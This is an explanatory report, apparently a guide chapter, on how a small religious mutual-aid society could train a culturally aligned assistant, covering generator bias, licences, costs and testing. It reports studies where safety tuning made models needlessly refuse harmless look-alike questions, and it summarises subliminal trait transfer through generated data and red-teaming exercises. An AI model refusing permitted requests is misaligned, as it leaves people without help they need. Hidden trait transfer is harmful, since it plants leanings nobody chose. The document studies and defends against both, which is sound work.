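A graft can work on more than one release of an assistant. Nutter and colleagues trained a single update for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and added it successfully to every later version they tried from the same base model. A new base model has different weights, so the society would have to train on the documents again. It could reuse the documents, the checked example answers and the 100 test questions, and most of the new human work would be judging the new model's answers. Before paying for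 any training, it should ask the new model the test questions with only the principles in its prompt, because a better model may not need the training.

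## Whose values come through when another model writes the data?

Under the society's plan for generated examples, a larger model writes nearly every word that the small model learns from. An obvious objection is that the society would be importing someone else's values. This objection depends on three premises: the larger model has values of its own, those values affect what it writes and how it judges, and the small model learns them along with everything else.

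### The generator's own leanings

Nearly all of the 21 models in Meta's study leaned secular and individualist in English. A group outside the West might hope to avoid this by using a model built for its own region. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works in India, using six models made for Indian languages and six global ones.

The researchers took 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans tend to disagree and put them to every model except GPT-4o. None of the models leaned significantly towards Indian opinion, and three of the six Indian models leaned towards American opinion. One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indian respondents, 30% said "very good" and 17% said "very bad". Sarvam-M, the largest of the Indian models, gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, almost the same as Meta's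 Llama 3.1.

Regional training sometimes made a model worse at Indian customs. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M was right 35% of the time when the prompt named only the country, compared with 61% for the Mistral model it was built from. For example, Sarvam-M answered that passing the salt with the left hand was acceptable.

The researchers blame pretraining text written mostly by Western internet users and fine-tuning data that is often machine-translated from English. They didn't test this explanation, and they didn't isolate the effect of having a model write the data. Their study does suggest that translating examples into a group's language does little to change the values in them.

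### From leanings to text

In the same study, 115 Indians wrote short essays, most of them with a model's suggestions. When the subject was a favourite food or public figure, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey, were not Indian. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, the model suggested a barbecue, which is how Americans celebrate theirs.

When the researchers told Sarvam-M that the writer was Indian, its first suggestions were always Indian, but it still used stock phrases such as "spices that tell a story". If the society gave a generator only the society's name and religion, the generator might choose the right funeral meal but describe it as a tourist would.

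*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) offers two reasons why a model may misrepresent a group's views. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so text that names a group is often written by outsiders, and a model asked to speak as a member may imitate them. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours a group's most typical opinion over its less common ones.

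To test this, the researchers collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States and from four models, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several identities, the models' answers were closer to the imitations than to the answers of people in the group. GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, explained its views on immigration partly by its inability to see pictures of crowds at the border.

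The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. Making GPT-4's word choice random enough to match the variety in people's wording produced answers that didn't make sense and still varied less in meaning. The models date from 2023, so newer ones may do better, but the researchers expect the problem to last as long as models learn mainly by predicting online text.

Prompting a model with a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought its answers somewhat closer to what Black participants wrote. The society could similarly give the generator real messages from members, with their permission, instead of asking it to write as "a member of a religious society".

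### Three generators, one template

Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared three generator models in their work on animal welfare. They gave each model the same template, had it write 1,000 documents, and trained a copy of the same Llama base model on each set.

| Model that wrote the documents | Score on the animal-welfare test |
|---|---|
| None (untrained base model) | 10.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.4% |
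| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.7% |

The choice of generator made a difference of up to nine points, but the experiment can't show that Gemini's values are more favourable to animals. The researchers trained only one model on each set, so some of the gap may be chance variation between training runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the test, and it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing. The researchers suspect that models built for speed or reasoning write less nuanced documents, which would be a difference in skill more than in values.

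All three sets raised the score by at least 27 points. Unrelated instruction data alone had raised the same base model's score to between 17% and 20%, but the instructions in the template still seem to have mattered more than which model filled it in.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Members can correct a mention of a barbecue or a tourist's phrase if they see it. But in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a model passes on a trait through text that shows no sign of it. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers, discarding any output that contained anything else. They then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers, and it often began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

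The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when all its parameters were trained, and 87% of the time when it was trained through the smallest possible adapter, a set of added parameters. Groups with little computing power usually use adapters, but most use larger ones, which transferred the preference less strongly.

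Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of adapter training (LoRA is the most common adapter method). One of their student models mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in training, but in only 13% when tested with no instructions. An untrained model did so 9% of the time. Feng and colleagues replied that full training can also transfer a preference, but needs far more data. They also found that adding new examples strengthened the effect, while repeating old ones did not.

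This kind of transfer is probably a minor concern for a community. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found in *Subliminal Steering* that the standard method worked clearly in only one of four models and failed for a full statement such as "AI is superior to humans". The transfer is also much weaker when teacher and student come from different base models, so a community could mostly avoid it by using a generator from another developer.

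### Ordinary answers carry leanings too

Choosing a student model from a different developer than the teacher's doesn't help as much when the teacher writes normal prose. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models to answer survey questions as the majority of one group would, such as Democrats or Republicans. Each of these teachers then answered 5,000 questions in common-sense reasoning, general knowledge or school mathematics, and the researchers trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. In every combination, the students of opposing teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers, though the size of the difference varied.

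Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied how models weigh harm to people against getting a job done. They trained one copy of Qwen3 to accept such harm and another to avoid it. These two teachers then answered science and reasoning questions, and the researchers trained student models on only the correct answers. None of the students' training data contained a harmful request or a refusal. The table shows how often the students later avoided harm when doing so conflicted with a business goal. For two of the rows, the researchers left out of training the words on which the two teachers would have made different choices, about 2% of the total.

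| Student, and words used in training | Taught by the harm-avoiding model | Taught by the harm-accepting model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, all words | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without the 2% | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 points |
| Granite 4.1 8B, all words | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |
| Granite 4.1 8B, without the 2% | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 points |

Much of the difference came from a few words that no reader would find suspicious, such as "how" and "rather". Granite is an IBM model, so the leaning passed from one developer's model to another's.

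The gap remained when a third model reworded the answers, and the rewording model also influenced the student. A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training when Mistral's Ministral reworded answers from the untrained Qwen3, and 18.6 points more often when Granite reworded them. The society should therefore take as much care in choosing the model that rewrites its answers as in choosing the one that drafts them.

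These experiments probably overstate the danger for an ordinary group. The researchers trained their teacher models to express opposing views, whereas a standard generator and a standard small model already give similar answers on most topics. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and it didn't consistently change how often students refused harmful requests. But the third premise, that a student can pick up leanings nobody deliberately put into the data, still holds.

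### Do the safeguards work?

**Starting from people's real answers** seems to help most. Agarwal and colleagues found that a classifier identified a PLURAL respondent's country 78% of the time from the generated text and 89% of the time from the original survey answers, so the generated text kept most of the differences between countries. The variety of views within each country also stayed close to the original. This is a much better result than Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's, probably because each PLURAL respondent supplied actual opinions instead of just a label.

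A survey answer determines which side the advice should take, but the generator fills in everything the survey didn't ask about. If the society's members say only that they value mutual aid, the generator determines whether the advice also tells a debtor to see a credit counsellor or tell her husband about the debt.

**Mixing several generators**, as PLURAL did, can't remove a leaning they all share, and training can strengthen it. Liu and colleagues found that when most of the training data reflected one group's opinions, the model usually favoured that group by an even larger margin on the questions the data covered. If two of the society's three generators tend to recommend a bank, the finished assistant may recommend banks more often than the examples do.

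Community members who check the examples can catch problems that a reader can see, such as a wrong custom or advice that breaks a principle. They can't catch a pattern in the use of the words "how" and "rather", so they also need to test the trained model, including on subjects that the examples never mention.

The society could do this by having two generators from different developers answer the same 500 prompts. It would train two copies of the small model on each set of answers, four in all, and ask every copy the same 100 questions. Differences between copies trained on the same set show how much answers vary by chance. Any larger difference between the sets comes from the generators, and members can choose the answer they prefer or write a better one. Two generators could still share a leaning, so members should also mark the questions that copies from both sets get wrong.

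**Validating the judge against local people** matters because a model can pass on its leanings without writing anything. In another of Tang and Yen's experiments, the students wrote their own answers and the teachers only scored them. Granite students avoided harm 42.5% of the time with the harm-avoiding teacher and 33.4% with the harm-accepting one. The teachers scored every word, which gives far more information than a choice between two answers, so a judge that only picks the better answer may have less influence. The society's test of its judge on 200 pairs would catch a leaning on the norms those pairs cover. Using a different model as judge would also avoid the doubt about Gemini's high score in the animal-welfare comparison.

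If a leaning still gets through, further training can sometimes correct it. Liu and colleagues gave models with strong party leanings a second round of example answers, and a roughly even mix of views brought all of them back to the middle. DPO left more of the original leaning, and needed a clear majority of opposing views to cancel a strong leaning. The researchers tested this only on questions the new examples covered. This gives the society a reason to finish with example answers written by its own members, on the subjects where testing has shown a problem.

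### Who allows training on a model's output?

A group also needs permission to use the text. OpenAI's services agreement bars business customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception". An older version of OpenAI's terms allowed customers to develop models meant mainly to categorise, classify or organise data. The society could have used that exception to train a filter that flags messages mentioning danger, but it did not clearly cover an assistant that gives advice. It is unclear whether a free assistant for 20,000 members competes with ChatGPT, and the clause sets no minimum size. Google's terms for Gemini and Anthropic's for Claude contain similar bans.

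Open-weight models usually give a group more freedom, but their licences differ. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to train on its output. Alibaba released its open Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't limit how people use the text the models generate. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 permits training other models on its output, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". Llama 2's licence forbade using its output to improve any other language model, so a group should read the licence for the exact version it plans to use.

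Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and AI companies have objected to it mainly when large rivals do it. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. A society that generates 3,500 answers about debt and mourning is unlikely to draw such an objection, but it could lose its account or be unable to share its dataset safely with similar groups.

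Public datasets can bring the same problem. OpenAI models generated Alpaca and part of PLURAL, and a lawyer would have to determine whether OpenAI's terms bind someone who only downloaded the data. The society can avoid this question by generating its own examples with a permissively licensed model and recording which model and version produced each one. The record would also let it find and replace the affected examples if it later discovered that those from one model advised debtors to go to the bank.

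## How much red-team data does a group need?

The society's 3,500 generated examples cover what its members usually ask about, and dangerous situations come up much less often. If one message in 1,000 comes from someone whose partner hits them, a random sample of 500 real messages has a 61% chance of containing none of them, since $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. A group that builds its training data from ordinary questions can miss the cases where a bad answer does the most damage, so people have to write those prompts on purpose.

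Outsiders also fail to notice some harms. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) separates "global" harms, which people recognise almost everywhere, from "local" ones, which take some knowledge of a culture or its history to recognise. One local example concerns schooling for the Badjao, an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out. International safety tests contain few such cases because, according to *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), they filter out regional disagreements to keep a global consensus. In the society, a stranger might not recognise a nickname for the stricter branch as an insult, or see how relatives could use talk of family honour to keep a frightened wife at home.

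### Many attempts, few authors

Anthropic published the first large public collection of red-team data in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 US crowdworkers to make a model behave badly. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, so the project produced preference pairs as well as prompts. The workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful.

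The collection is large, but about 50 Americans made roughly 80% of the attempts, so it mostly reflects what they thought to try. Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 82% were white and only one identified as Middle Eastern or North African.

Public exercises have since grown much larger. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a month-long contest in spring 2025 made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded. The contest tested AI agents for 44 harmful behaviours that its organisers had chosen in advance, so even at this scale it would miss a local harm that wasn't on the list.

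### Prompts from people who know the place

For the Aya red-teaming set, Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 prompts. The writers marked 34% of them as local, from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The researchers took 100 prompts per language, half of them local, and had a model rephrase them into 5,457 training prompts. They mixed these with about 30,000 general examples and trained Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters, first on preferred answers and then with DPO. Harmful answers fell by 54.7% on a test in six languages.

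Training on local harms alone worked best. The model then gave harmful answers to 7.6% of local prompts and 8.0% of global ones, compared with 10.7% and 12.2% after training on global harms alone. This is encouraging for a community, but odd, because training on both kinds did no better than training on global harms alone. The advantage was also much smaller without the DPO step, and some of it may be chance variation between training runs.

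Native speakers judged the models more harshly than GPT-4 did. In a smaller check, they found 30.5% of the trained model's answers harmful, down from 56.7% before training. GPT-4 found 14.4% of the trained model's answers harmful, so a group that relies on a model judge could miss about half of the harm its members would see.

Singapore's government tried a different format, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, first agreed on the biases that mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants added caste to the list, and Koreans added physical appearance. The organisers told everyone to write as an ordinary user would, without tricks. In half a day the experts found 1,335 answers that annotators accepted as biased, and 86% of these needed only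 one message. Another 308 people, taking part online, found 1,887 more.

In one Indonesian case, a user asked for advice that would persuade a friend's wife to give up her job, and the model wrote it, citing her duties as a Muslim. The request was polite and contained no alarming words, but the answer used a community's own values against one of its members. The society's assistant could fail in the same way if a husband asked it to explain why a good wife keeps the peace.

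The 2026 exercise had over 80 participants from 14 countries, but it tested whether apps leak data, not whether they understand a culture (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) is closer to the earlier aim of testing cultural understanding. It uses 25 kinds of harm specific to each country, drawn from local institutions, platforms and laws, and separately tests for sensitivities hidden in everyday requests.

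### How many safety examples change a model?

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. They used the mix to train two LLaMA models and a Falcon model, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each safety example paired a harmful question from Anthropic's 2022 collection with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5. Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA answered 44 of 50 malicious instructions unsafely. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made the models' answers substantially less harmful and did not measurably weaken their ordinary abilities.

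With 2,000 examples, however, the model was needlessly cautious in answering more than half of 50 harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as one about killing weeds. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports a similar trade-off, with further examples bringing smaller safety gains and more needless refusals. Bianchi and colleagues also found that examples phrased as questions gave less protection against harmful requests phrased as instructions, so a group should vary the phrasing of its prompts as its members do.

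Later studies produced refusals with far less data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten examples. Its average safety score rose from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset the examples came from. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single example, selected from 10,000 candidates, largely restored refusals in models that had lost them in fine-tuning. As with LIMA, the training presumably brought out what the models already knew, so one example can't teach them to refuse a harm they have never learned to recognise.

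Training on ten examples also made the reasoning model needlessly refuse harmless questions that look like harmful ones. The share of these look-alikes it answered fell from 100% to between 30% and 52%, so a large number of examples can't be the only cause. One full dataset of 959 examples included harmless requests, and its responses contained reasoning about whether each request was harmful. A model trained on it still answered 81% of the look-alikes, compared with 44% after training on ten purely harmful examples from the same set. But it also gave harmful answers to 40% of the prompts in another safety test, so it balanced helpfulness and safety less well than one would conclude from the 81% alone.

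The wording of the answers matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and separated the refusal itself ("I can't help with that") from the reason for it. They then trained four base models on different combinations. The table shows the share of harmless prompts resembling harmful ones that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

| Safety examples | Refusal only | Refusal and reason | Reason only |
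|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 34% | 66% |

All of these versions complied with at most 6% of the requests in two tests of harmful prompts. Stock refusals seem to teach a model to react to alarming words, and adding more of them strengthens that reaction. Reasons alone avoided this in Llama, but the other three models became more cautious with more data. Qwen2.5, for example, went from answering 71% of the look-alikes to 56%. Reasons that named the specific danger worked better than general ones.

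For the society, a needless refusal can itself do harm. A model that refuses to discuss violence or corpses would fail to give the helpline number to a woman who mentions that her husband hit her, or practical instructions to a member preparing a relative's body for burial.

### Can a model write the local prompts?

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 2,500 harmful English prompts into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. Gemma 4 turned each prompt into a template with labelled blanks, translated it, and filled the blanks with harmful details, harmless ones, or the names of local groups, institutions and events. Only about 97,000 prompts, or 5%, contain these local names.

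On a separate test set built in the same way, prompts with local details and prompts with generic ones led to unsafe answers about equally often when the rest of the wording stayed the same, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours involved were common to both. English results were also a poor guide to other languages. Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to none of the English prompts but to 13.7% of the translations, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did worse in English than in translation.

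The researchers then trained several small assistants on a mix of refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, followed by DPO.

| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless versions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

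Generated data can make a model safer in many languages. But Olmo became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, and all three models lost a good deal of mathematical ability, perhaps because of the general instructions in the mix.

Safety experts who between them spoke 11 of the languages checked a sample. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, because they thought many of those prompts were still harmful. A group using this method should check the harmless versions at least as carefully as the harmful ones, since labeling a harmful prompt "harmless" could teach the model to help with something it shouldn't.

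The templates also work only when a few words make a prompt harmful. When the woman in the society asks how to word an apology to her husband, the harm lies in what he did and what the elders told her, not in any single word. Substituting words in an English prompt about weapons won't produce that situation. *XL-SafetyBench* notes that translated prompts inherit the kinds of harm in their English source, and the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) says that translation can change the harm.

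Real local material makes a better seed for red-team prompts. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) generates prompts about disinformation from published fact checks, so developers can update the prompts as local rumours change. The society's mediators and volunteers could similarly describe situations they have dealt with, leaving out anything that identifies a member.

Professional red-teamers often lack this kind of help. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. A membership organisation already has people with the right knowledge, who can otherwise be hard to hire. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) notes this difficulty for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin.

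### What the society can borrow

| Kind of harm | Where the prompts come from | What members do |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, drugs, fraud | Public datasets | Test the model before and after training |
| Suicide and violence at home | Public datasets | Rewrite the answers with local helplines and advice |
| Misuse of the mediator rule, family honour, pressure on mourners to sign papers, insults between branches | Members | Write the prompts, the answers and harmless versions |

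A finished assistant already refuses most requests in the first row. The society mainly has to make sure that training on grief and debt doesn't weaken those refusals, and adding a few hundred borrowed examples to the training data should help. Borrowed prompts can't cover the last row, a gap that was probably also a weakness of the collective constitution experiment.

For the last row, members could describe 60 harmful situations and write a harmless counterpart to each. For example, they could pair a husband's request for help persuading his wife to drop a complaint with a couple's request for help preparing for mediation over money. If a model expands each of the 120 prompts into ten, the society gets 1,200 examples, half of them harmful. The 600 harmful ones fall within the range that worked for Bianchi and colleagues, but that range comes from work on general harms. Nobody has measured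 how many examples a model needs to learn a local harm.

Testing also needs new prompts. If 60 random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. The society would need about 300 tests without a failure to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%.

### The people who write and read it

Ganguli and colleagues worried that the work might harm their crowdworkers, so they warned workers about the content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. They paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and workers could complete at least two sets an hour. In surveys and informal feedback, the workers reported that they enjoyed the task and felt no significant negative emotions.

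This is only partly reassuring, because workers who disliked the task could stop, and most of the material came from a small number who kept going. The society can't avoid topics as freely, since someone has to write about domestic violence, and the members who understand it best may have lived through it.

IMDA called annotation the most difficult part of the Singapore exercise. Annotators struggled to finish in time and to sort borderline answers into "harmful" and "not harmful", and they rejected about 40% of what participants had flagged. The society should therefore have two people read each answer, although this doubles the exposure to harmful material. At three minutes per reading, reading 1,200 answers twice would take 120 hours, or ten hours each for 12 members.

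A domestic violence worker could draft the hardest situations, because she deals with them at work. Readers should work in short sessions and be free to skip a subject without giving a reason. Members of a community this size may recognise one another's stories, so the society should change the details of real cases before anyone else reads them, and think carefully before publishing the dataset.

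## When is something other than data the limit?

The mutual-aid society now has plans for example answers, ratings, written principles and 1,200 red-team examples, and most of these would take its members no more than a few hundred hours. More data will not help if the assistant fails for a reason other than a lack of data. To find the cause, the society can change one thing at a time, ask the assistant the same questions again, and see whether members accept more of the answers.

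### Has the model read about the group?

Comparisons only help a model that already gives some good answers, so the society should first sample 20 answers to each of its questions. If members would accept one in ten of the model's answers, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including an acceptable one. If none of the 20 answers to a question about the first week of mourning is acceptable, the society should add a page of facts about its customs to the prompt and try again. If the new answers are good, the model only lacked the facts. If they are still bad, the model is probably too weak in the society's language or at reasoning about its members' situations, and the society needs a better model. In Guo and colleagues' Japanese tests, a better model also seemed to matter more than preference labels.

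*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026) examines how often training data gives a model the chance to learn about any culture. The researchers, who work at Cohere, used one of the company's models to label 5.6 million samples from public datasets. A sample counted as cultural if it involved things like customs, holidays, local names or social norms.

| Dataset | Type of data | Share with cultural content |
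|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining text | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction data | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference data | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning examples | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction data from a multilingual community | 68.0% |

The researchers describe a consistent decline in the cultural share from one training stage to the next, but the share is larger in the preference dataset than in the instruction dataset. Part of the drop after pretraining comes from a shift towards technical subjects, especially mathematics, which makes up 42% of the Dolci samples and 89% of the OpenThoughts samples. Even without mathematics, only about 18% of the Dolci samples would be cultural. The share also drops within single subjects, such as the humanities and arts, where it is 88% in CulturaX and 49% in Dolci.

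The table probably exaggerates the drop. The model labelled whole documents from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later datasets, and a long document is more likely to mention a holiday. The researchers also took 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so English makes up a much smaller share of their sample than of ordinary web text. People who checked some of the labels often disagreed about what counts as cultural.

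Sahu and colleagues then tried to improve small models with 3.35 billion parameters. Further training of a finished assistant on 474,800 cultural examples raised its score on a test of social norms by only 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. Training a base model on the full dataset, with each example labeled by features such as country and kind of cultural content, worked better. This model scored 8 points higher on social norms than one trained without the labels, but one point lower on everyday cultural knowledge. The labels seem to have helped the model use what the data contained, without giving it new facts.

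The researchers say they do not know how much cultural data a model needs. Their figures describe countries and languages, and a society of 20,000 people may not appear in any of these datasets. An essay from the National University of Singapore argues that a model is "inherently incapable" of cultural alignment if its training data lacked the necessary context. That claim is too strong here, because many of the society's rules fit on a few pages that the model can read in the prompt. The claim is more plausible for a language the model can barely write, or for things that members know but have never written down.

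### What training and running a model costs

Most of the studies that tried to set a model's values used models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, which now cost very little to train. If the society's 3,500 generated examples average 500 tokens each and the model goes through them three times, it trains on 5.25 million tokens. The table shows what this would cost at the November 2026 prices of two companies that train open-weight models for customers, Together AI (*Pricing*) and Thinking Machines (*Models & Pricing*).

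| Model | Total parameters | Company | Price per million tokens | Cost for the society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | Together AI | $0.34 | $4 (minimum charge) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | Thinking Machines | $1.46 | $8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Thinking Machines | $4.84 | $25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Thinking Machines | $32.00 | $168 |

These prices are for instruction training. Together AI charges about two and a half times as much per token for DPO. Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* puts the cost of a small reinforcement learning run on Kimi K3 at about $65. Fireworks argues that training an adapter is now so cheap that the hard part is deciding what to reward. It sells this service and has an interest in making it sound easy, but its competitors' prices support the point about cost.

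A group that wants to train the largest models on its own hardware needs a very expensive machine. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more post-training, so it should need about the same hardware. The K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Spheron, which rents out graphics processors, estimates that running K3 in a compressed form takes about 1,515 gigabytes of memory and that training an adapter adds roughly 50%. The total of about 2,270 gigabytes would barely fit on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors. Spheron rents such a machine for about $47 an hour.

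Neither Together AI nor Thinking Machines lists Mistral Large 4 for fine-tuning, although Mistral has released the weights. The model has a trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight H200 processors, which Mistral says are enough to run the smaller Large 3, have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total. That leaves little room for training, so a group would probably need the same kind of machine as for Kimi. The group would also need to check the licence first, since Mistral planned to use its own terms, as Franzen reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).

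Hardware requirements depend heavily on the method. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4* guide has a recipe for fine-tuning a 119-billion-parameter model, which the company tested on 32 H100 processors. But KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* reports that two to four gaming graphics cards can fine-tune a 671-billion-parameter model if the computer has enough ordinary memory. KVCache-AI tested the method on style, translation tone and medical questions.

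Running the assistant can cost far more than training it. Renting one H100 continuously at Together AI's on-demand rate of $3.99 an hour costs about $35,000 a year, and Spheron's eight-processor machine would cost about $409,000. The society could avoid most of this cost by running a small model on its own computer, or by using a service such as Fireworks that loads many customers' adapters onto one shared model.

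The society could also skip training and put its principles in the prompt of a large hosted model. Suppose members ask 100,000 questions a year. Each prompt includes 5,000 tokens of principles and facts, and the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for each question. This would cost about $3,000 a year at Together AI's prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The society should therefore compare this option with its trained small model on the same questions. If only the large model gives acceptable answers, and the society cannot pay for it or will not send members' messages to an outside company, computing power is the limit.

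A group that trains through a company also depends on what the company continues to offer. In June 2026 Thinking Machines retired all its Llama models, including the 8-billion-parameter version that many of the value-setting studies used. A group should download both its adapter and the original weights so it can run them elsewhere.

### When members disagree

If a share $p$ of members prefers answer A to answer B, two members picked at random will agree with probability

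$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

This gives 82% agreement when nine in ten members prefer A, 58% when seven in ten do, and 50% when the members are evenly divided. Collecting more labels measures the division more precisely but does not reduce it.

Low agreement can also come from careless reading or a badly worded question. To distinguish these from disagreement about the norm, the society could show the same members 50 pairs of answers twice, two weeks apart. If members mostly repeat their own choices but often differ from one another, they disagree about the norm. If they often change their own choices, the society should rewrite the question or the candidate answers and ask again.

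Some projects find high agreement between raters. When Guo and colleagues had more native speakers rate a sample of the answers in CARE, the scores were very similar to those of the first raters, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Many of CARE's questions concern established customs, proverbs and local facts, so the society should not expect agreement this high when it asks how strict the assistant should be with someone who has borrowed from the common fund twice and not repaid.

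Disagreement does the most harm when different people label different examples. Suppose the elders think that a wife whose husband controls all the money should see a mediator, while the volunteers who work with frightened wives think she may be in danger. If each side labels half the examples, the model learns from contradictory answers. If only one side labels them, its view becomes the society's policy without anyone else deciding that it should. Before collecting any labels on the question, the society has to decide who has the authority to settle it.

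### Testing with local people

A group needs test questions that it has not used for training or as seeds for generated prompts. Guo and colleagues set aside 150 per culture, 30 in each of five categories. If members judge each answer acceptable or not, 150 questions give a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Thirty questions give a margin of 18 points, which is too wide to show whether the assistant answers questions about grief better than questions about debt.

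Comparing two models on the same questions is more sensitive. If training fixes 24 of the 150 answers and spoils 9, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. Members should see the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. Once the society uses the failures to write new training examples, those questions are no longer unseen, so it should keep a second set for the final test.

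*ExCAM* (2026), which studies cultural errors in text, gives an idea of what human checking costs. Four people annotated 100 samples between them, spending four to six hours each, at an estimated cost of €340.

A model judge is cheaper, but its judgments may not reflect the local norm. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, to read 31 short exchanges with an AI and say whether the AI showed a particular fault, partly showed it, or did not show it. In one exchange, the AI says that *usog*, a Filipino folk belief, does not explain a medical problem, but agrees to help record a visit alongside the symptoms. Participants had to decide whether this encouraged a delusion. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 such questions of interpretation.

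The researchers' chosen judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human majority's answer 67.7% of the time. Five people cannot represent a country, and another model wrote the exchanges, so part of the mismatch may be noise. Newer judges may also do better. But an error rate of about a third is high for deciding whether a few weeks of training improved an assistant.

Judges agreed with people most in the countries where people agreed most with one another, such as Nigeria. A low score for a judge can therefore mean that the group is divided. The society can check by having three members rate each answer. If members agree with one another 85% of the time but with the judge only 68% of the time, the problem is the judge. If both figures are 68%, the judge agrees with members as often as another member would, and the problem is disagreement among the members.

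General test results are also a poor substitute for local ones. Ayad and colleagues scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 for political bias on a scale from 1 to 10. It averaged 8.78 when the test conversations mentioned no country and 2.72 across the 12 countries, although these scores came from the same imperfect judge.

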